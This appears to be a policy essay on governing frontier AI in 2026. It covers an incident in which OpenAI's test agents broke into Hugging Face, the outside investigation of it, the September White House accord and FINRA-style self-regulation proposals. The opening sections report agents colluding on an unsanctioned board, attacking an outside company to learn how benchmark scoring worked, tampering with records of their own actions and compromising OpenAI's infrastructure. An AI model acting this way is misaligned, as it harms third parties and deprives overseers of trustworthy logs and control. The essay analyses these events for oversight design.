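In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Hugging Face's security alarms detected the intrusion, and its forensic team later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the company's logs. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents were responsible. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents had been trying to steal solutions to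 the benchmark.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack, and OpenAI, which had caused it, disclosed the source. Neither step appears to have depended on a government forum. A forum could not easily have helped prevent the break-in either. The June order's framework was not yet due, and it provides for government access shortly before a model's release, whereas one of the models involved was internal to OpenAI. The testing agreements let officials examine a model but not continuously monitor everything a company's agents do, and the September accord did not yet exist.

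The EU code, which OpenAI had signed, came closest. It requires signatories to notify the AI Office within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so it is debatable whether they covered an experiment with an internal model. Such reports are also confidential, and the Commission's enforcement powers began three weeks after the attack.

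OpenAI invited two staff members from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to carry out the outside investigation. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), shows how much voluntary access can reveal and where its limits are.

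The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unsanctioned message board, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scoring worked, more than to steal the answers. This corrected OpenAI's first explanation, and it matters for prevention because locking away the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

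The investigation also found that some agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a company's logs. In roughly 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had succeeded in places, though only on a small scale.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded its response and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators wanted to print more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

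Time was also short. Three people reading for ten hours on each of the six days would have had about eight minutes for each of the 1,300 records, all of which were extremely long. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. To OpenAI's credit, it invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the work. Its investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. CBEST testers face a similar pressure, but a bank's supervisor will demand another test.

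In aviation, the NTSB decides what to investigate after a crash, can compel evidence and controls its own report, though manufacturers and airlines supply technical help. If a similar body had investigated the break-in, it could have followed the evidence into the earlier training incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. This would be an improvement, but a company could still decline unless a law required it.

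The courts provided another way to scrutinise OpenAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class-action lawsuit alleging that the break-in violated a California law on computer access. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that tests went ahead without adequate checks. If the report is right, people inside the company knew of a weakness that no forum uncovered. California also sued OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a public authority may be able to demand documents that METR could not.

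### What did the September accord add?

The break-in and similar incidents at other companies led to a new agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it from outside. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company corrects any problems.

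The accord's design is sensible, and its first layer covers models before release, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened. But the accord creates no legal requirement and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists "police yourselves" among the accord's terms. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, have not signed it.

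Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

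The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promise than it was under the original text. But their order is awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will check, and the company writes those standards itself. Hiring an auditor is also only an output. If the auditor found a fault and the company corrected it, that would be evidence of changed practice.

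The auditors' independence will matter a great deal. Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and other specialists proposed conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They proposed, among other things, that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, give it other significant business or make its payment depend on its findings. They also proposed that evaluators should have full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. METR's investigation met some of these conditions, but METR did not have full editorial control because OpenAI could redact its report. The accord asks for an independent auditor, but the commitments announced so far do not specify any of these protections.

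The letter also gives some evidence of how much the accord changed, because it cites earlier statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft in favour of embedding outside evaluators. The leaders of four of the six signatories had therefore already called in public for something like the accord's outside check. The accord may have changed more at Meta and Nvidia, just as the Seoul commitments seem to have mattered most to the slower companies. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to such evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

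### Did cooperation build capacity or delay binding rules?

Supporters of these arrangements can point to skills and access that governments did not have before. In 2023 few officials could have tested a frontier model. Three years later CAISI and AISI were finding flaws that developers had missed, and the Bank of England was using AISI's results to judge the danger to banks. Voluntary access let the institutes start work without waiting for a law and gave them practice with real models, which any future regulator would need.

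Critics reply that the same arrangements gave official approval to company policies and took the pressure off lawmakers. The September accord fits this description best. It imposed no legal duty on its signatories, most of whom had already endorsed its central idea. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to promote working with AI companies over regulating them. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for legislation, which Trump continued to oppose.

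The evidence that these forums delayed regulation is weaker than the evidence for legitimation. Congress was already at an impasse on AI, so it might have passed nothing even without the accord. Latham & Watkins list laws on frontier models that California and New York had enacted by June 2026, and a bill that Illinois had just passed, so voluntary arrangements did not stop state lawmakers. In Europe, cooperation with developers followed from a binding law, though companies softened some of the detail. The strongest evidence of delay would be a government abandoning a planned rule because companies had promised to act. The cut from 90 days to 30 comes close, but both versions came from the same deregulatory administration, and industry pushback seems to have persuaded it more than any promise did.

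Both readings are therefore partly right. The testing agreements built real technical capacity, while the accord has so far mostly given official standing to promises. A government that relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models also has a reason not to antagonise them, and METR's frankness about its own drafting suggests that this pressure is real. The EU's AI Office is better protected because the law lets it insist on access if a company refuses, but it still needs people who can use that access as well as CAISI's testers did.

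## Should a supervised industry body regulate frontier AI?

In 2026 several people proposed that the United States set up a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members. It would replace the country's voluntary arrangements with frontier AI developers, either at once or in stages. They favour a supervised version, in which a public authority approves the rules and oversees the body. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body would be a clear improvement on a voluntary forum, but only if the public authority could test models itself and stop a release without waiting for the industry to act.

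### How FINRA governs brokers

A brokerage firm cannot trade securities in the United States unless it joins FINRA. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* counts 3,249 member firms and 634,508 individual brokers at the end of 2024. Member fees provide most of FINRA's budget of roughly $1.5 billion. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, supervises it. Its board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member, and 10 governors from the industry.

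*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how FINRA makes and enforces rules. FINRA drafts a rule and sends it to the SEC. The public can comment on a substantial change before the SEC decides, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

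A voluntary forum has none of these powers. When CMORG advised British banks in June 2026 to prepare for faster repairs, it could do nothing to a bank that ignored the advice, whereas a broker that ignores a FINRA rule can lose its business.

### Has FINRA kept brokers honest?

FINRA's *Key Statistics* list 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024, $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, $24 million in restitution and four expelled firms. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found 22% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, but a 77% increase in the total value of sanctions. Neither trend shows whether customers became safer. Cases can fall because brokers behave better or because FINRA scrutinizes them less, and a few large penalties can raise the total.

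Research on brokers' behaviour is less favourable to FINRA. In a 2019 study, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of US financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. The true rate of misconduct may be higher, because brokers and firms supply much of the information in FINRA's public records, and the think tank Third Way cites evidence that many omit incriminating details. The 2019 study cannot show how brokers would behave without FINRA, because there is no comparable group outside it.

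Members of such a body can also break the rules together. In 1994 two academics noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers, but outsiders exposed the practice. The SEC later required more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public.

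FINRA's critics disagree about the remedy. Peirce, a researcher who later became an SEC commissioner, wrote that FINRA is not accountable to the public, Congress, the president or the courts. That overstates the problem, because members can appeal to a court, but customers and voters have much less influence. In *Reforming FINRA*, Burton (2017) argued for better due process and more transparency. In March 2026 Brad Sherman, a senior House Democrat, asked whether the SEC should absorb FINRA (Longo, 2026, *Dem Lawmaker Questions If Finra Should Be Folded into SEC*).

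### Who proposed a FINRA for AI?

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published the first of the 2026 proposals on 29 April. Under the proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency and require frontier developers to join an industry body, which would grow out of the existing Frontier Model Forum. The body could suspend a model or fine its developer, and the agency would have the final say.

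Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) followed in June and linked to Thomas's article. Google called its version a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, and suggested that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department could oversee it. At first, private auditors would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. Audits against common technical standards would come later. In Google's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) described the audits as "voluntary".

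Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal version of this idea on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that would test models for dangerous abilities for up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US. The body might also coordinate a slowdown in development. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

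Three days later Bloomberg reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. The story, which Claims Journal (2026) republished, relied on unnamed sources, who said that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that President Trump had not yet seen it. They did not explain how the body would be funded or what tests it would run.

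On 30 July, Thomas (2026) returned to the subject in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, dropping the earlier idea of a permanent board seat for every developer. Developers would instead elect a minority of the board, and the supervisor would develop from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. This is the most detailed proposal and the only one to specify what happens when a developer disputes a finding.

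No bill or official plan based on FINRA appears to have followed by early December 2026. The government instead obtained the voluntary September accord and set its deadlines through a new task force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Bessent is a member, so the idea may still have an advocate there.

Industry leaders disagree about how frontier AI should be regulated, although the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI all praised Hassabis's proposal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI favours a US-led international body that would certify countries and companies.

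### Four premises behind the proposal

The argument for a supervised industry body rests on four claims:

1. Developers have the expertise that good rules require.
2. The rules must change faster than Congress can legislate.
3. Public approval of the rules limits capture.
4. Members will police one another, because one firm's failure harms them all.

The claim about expertise is partly true. Developers know how they trained a model and what their internal tests found, and outsiders usually do not. But government testers have found flaws that developers missed, so people outside the companies can also be skilled at testing. Governments mostly lack guaranteed access and money. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could, in theory, let a public regulator pay that much out of industry fees, but argues that in practice it grants such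 freedom to self-regulatory organisations. This contrast is slightly overstated, because national banks already fund the federal agency that supervises them, and that agency sets its own pay scale, though nowhere near $1 million.

AI changes too fast for Congress to write the technical rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, so a rule that took four months to approve could arrive after the next model came out. That is a reason to let an expert body write the details, but that body could equally be a public agency. An industry body's main advantage would be the fast route for minor changes, which is also where public control is weakest. For example, raising the score at which a model counts as dangerous might look like a minor benchmark update, but it could exempt a model from further tests, and the developer could release it before the supervisor had reviewed the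 change.

Requiring a public supervisor's approval limits capture only if the supervisor understands what it is approving and checks what happens afterwards. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules, and GAO's *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024) counts 21 inspections of FINRA that the SEC began in three years, on subjects including conflicts of interest. The SEC knows the brokerage business, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A supervisor without its own testers would be in the same position as the bank supervisors who could not tell that a bank's risk model was too optimistic.

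An industry body could also do the minimum. Thomas expects it to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop, unless it faces pressure. The supervisor should therefore be able to request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the body's response is inadequate. This power would provide an enforcement backstop, but a president who controls the supervisor could use it to weaken rules as well as strengthen them.

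The weakest argument for a supervised industry body is that its members will police one another. It has some support, because one developer's trouble can spread to its rivals. In the summer of 2026, the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models led OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in the hope of avoiding the same treatment. But a developer can also win customers when a competitor's model goes offline, and the chemical industry's shared reputation did not make its members cut pollution faster than other firms.

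Thomas relies more on rivalry. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company should want it enforced. This could work for a rule on how developers store their models, but it would work badly for a rule that delays every release by a month, because all the members would gain from lax enforcement, as the Nasdaq dealers gained from wide price gaps. The law would therefore have to require the body to enforce its rules even if its members objected. Thomas proposes such a duty and would let the supervisor punish the body for neglecting it.

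### A dozen members instead of 3,000

An AI body might have only a dozen members. If all members paid equal fees, one brokerage firm would supply about 0.03% of FINRA's fees, and one AI developer about 8% of the AI body's. A developer's threat to stop cooperating would therefore be far more serious than a brokerage firm's. Thomas replies that the public and the supervisor can watch a dozen companies more closely than thousands of brokers, among whom a fraudster can hide. He is right about what the companies do in public, but much of what matters happens inside them.

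Large developers could also use the rules to keep out competitors. Small brokerage firms have long complained that FINRA targets them because they cannot afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). Thomas answers that compliance would cost little compared with the billions that a frontier model requires. The greater danger is that large developers could influence who counts as a frontier developer. Google and Thomas would both begin with models trained using about 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and later switch to a test of what a model can do. Google would let the industry body or a federal standards agency write that test. Thomas would have the supervisor write it, which is safer because the industry body's existing members have a stake in the definition.

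A majority of independent board members would help, though perhaps less than it seems. If FINRA's ten industry governors voted together, they would need only two of the 12 public governors to win. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that public members' conflicts of interest can shift over time. They identify five unresolved design questions: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

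On independence, industry funding has been compared with the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers whose bonds they rated before the 2008 crisis. FINRA's fee income rises with trading volume and industry revenue, and it returned $150 million to member firms in 2025 (FINRA, 2026). Thomas would instead charge companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer controlled the money, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also develop AI models. Nguyen and colleagues would use only non-industry money to define what "safe" means and let developers pay for shared testing tools. They would also tie those payments to multiyear access to models, including internal ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its access.

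### Secrecy and agreements between rivals

A body that tested every frontier model would hold information that foreign spies and criminals want. Google would send audit reports to the FARO in confidence, after giving developers a chance to correct problems. Publishing a method for getting past a model's safeguards would be reckless, but keeping everything secret would also hide weak enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, sharing findings with the developer in confidence and classifying the details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels of secrecy fixed from the start, because national security restrictions tend to expand when they are undefined.

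Cooperation between competitors also raises antitrust problems. If three developers agreed on their own to delay their next models, customers could reasonably suspect a cartel. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would raise much the same suspicion unless the law allowed it. Thomas therefore wants an antitrust exception for safety coordination. The exception should be narrow, covering shared tests and publicly approved delays but not prices or the division of customers. The supervisor should also have to explain any slowdown.

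### Harm that no fine can repair

FINRA can make a broker repay a customer, but nobody could compensate the victims of an epidemic started with a model's help. The developer would probably go bankrupt before paying more than a fraction of the claims. An AI body would therefore have to act before harm occurred, so it would depend on tests much more than FINRA does.

Those tests are still immature. Nguyen and colleagues write that models outgrow benchmarks, that results lack a stated margin of uncertainty, and that a certificate is weak evidence about a model that has since changed. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one version of a model. That avoids false precision but, as with the chemical industry's certificates, does not show that the procedures work. The body would need both model tests and process checks, and a way to act on suspicion when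 neither was conclusive.

The proposals also differ on when oversight would apply, and this difference probably matters most for safety. Google and Hassabis concentrate on the period before release, but the Hugging Face break-in involved an internal model. Thomas would require tests for internal models too and would let staff audit training and later monitoring.

### Foreign developers and open-weight models

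A US body could not easily discipline a company in China, such as Moonshot, which in July unveiled Kimi K3, a rival to more expensive American systems. Thomas would require foreign developers to follow the rules without giving them votes, and would bar American cloud companies from offering foreign models that the body had not certified. A determined person could still reach an uncertified model through a server abroad. Nguyen and colleagues add that allies may not accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, so they would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups.

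Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. No regulator can recall them or stop someone from removing their safeguards. Thomas proposes a public register of tested open-weight models. American companies could offer only registered models and would have to attest that they had not weakened them. This would cover most business use, but someone planning an attack would not register. A public agency would face the same gap, so the gap is a reason to test these models before publication and strengthen other defences, not to prefer one kind of regulator.

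### Would self-regulation turn into federal control?

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that supervised self-regulation tends not to last. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in. After gaps emerged, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and discipline in 1975. Part of the pressure for more government control is constitutional, since Congress cannot give a private body coercive power unless the government keeps control over it. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case.

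This creates a dilemma for AI. If the government supervises the body loosely, a private organisation could decide whether a company may sell a product worth billions. If it supervises closely, the body acquires the approvals, appeals and delays that it was supposed to avoid. The dilemma is manageable because routine tests can run quickly while the slower procedures apply only to a ban or a large penalty. The history also weakens Cato's worry in one respect, because Congress expanded the SEC's role partly because self-regulation had left gaps.

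Cato proposes several specialised bodies instead of one. A body for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. Specialists might design better tests, and no single body would hold all the power. But one frontier model can pose both risks, so its developer would need several approvals. Cato also does not assign loss of control to any particular agency, which is a serious omission because no existing agency regulates it.

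### Two alternatives

A public licensing agency would itself decide whether a developer could release a model. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the toughest version, in which advanced models would need approval from a new federal department and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance in the present Congress. Senators from both parties have also discussed a milder bill that would let the government block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court. In September they were still arguing over who would test models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

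The other alternative is to license private evaluators. Under a House discussion draft from June, CAISI would license independent organisations to audit developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. California's SB 813 would offer legal benefits to companies that chose to have a licensed organisation verify their models.

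| | Supervised industry body | Public licensing agency | Licensed private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Compulsory once a law requires membership | Compulsory | Compulsory only if the law requires an audit |
| Independence | Public majority on the board, but industry money | No industry seats, but exposed to lobbying and to the president | Weak if developers choose and pay the evaluator |
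| Speed | Fast for minor rules, months for major ones | Slow unless Congress simplifies hiring and rulemaking | Fast changes in method, within standards the agency sets |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, subject to appeal | Yes, subject to court review | None unless an agency acts on the findings |

Private evaluators could start soonest, since several already exist, but developers might shop around for a pass. Suppose each evaluator has a 70% chance of failing an unsafe model. A developer that must accept the first verdict has a 30% chance of a pass. If it can try three independent evaluators and keep the best result, the chance rises to about 66%. The agency could prevent this by assigning the evaluator and receiving every report.

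The public agency's main advantage over the industry body is in stopping a release that all the large developers want. The industry body is better placed to hire experts and keep tests up to date. A public supervisor could therefore hold the rights to access a model and block its release, while an industry-funded body drafted technical rules and ran most of the tests. Steele (2026), in a commentary on the lessons of financial crises for the Roosevelt Institute think tank, likewise sees only a narrow role for self-regulation, alongside public oversight. Thomas's second design comes close to this division, provided that the supervisor keeps enough testers to check the industry body's work.

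Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which can shield cooperation between companies from antitrust claims, and that the government buy AI only from companies that follow its standards. This would give the testers practice. Hassabis's plan has a similar voluntary stage but does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If developers could influence that decision, they could keep the scheme voluntary by repeatedly disputing the tests. A law could prevent this by setting the date for compulsory testing in advance and requiring the supervisor to justify any delay.
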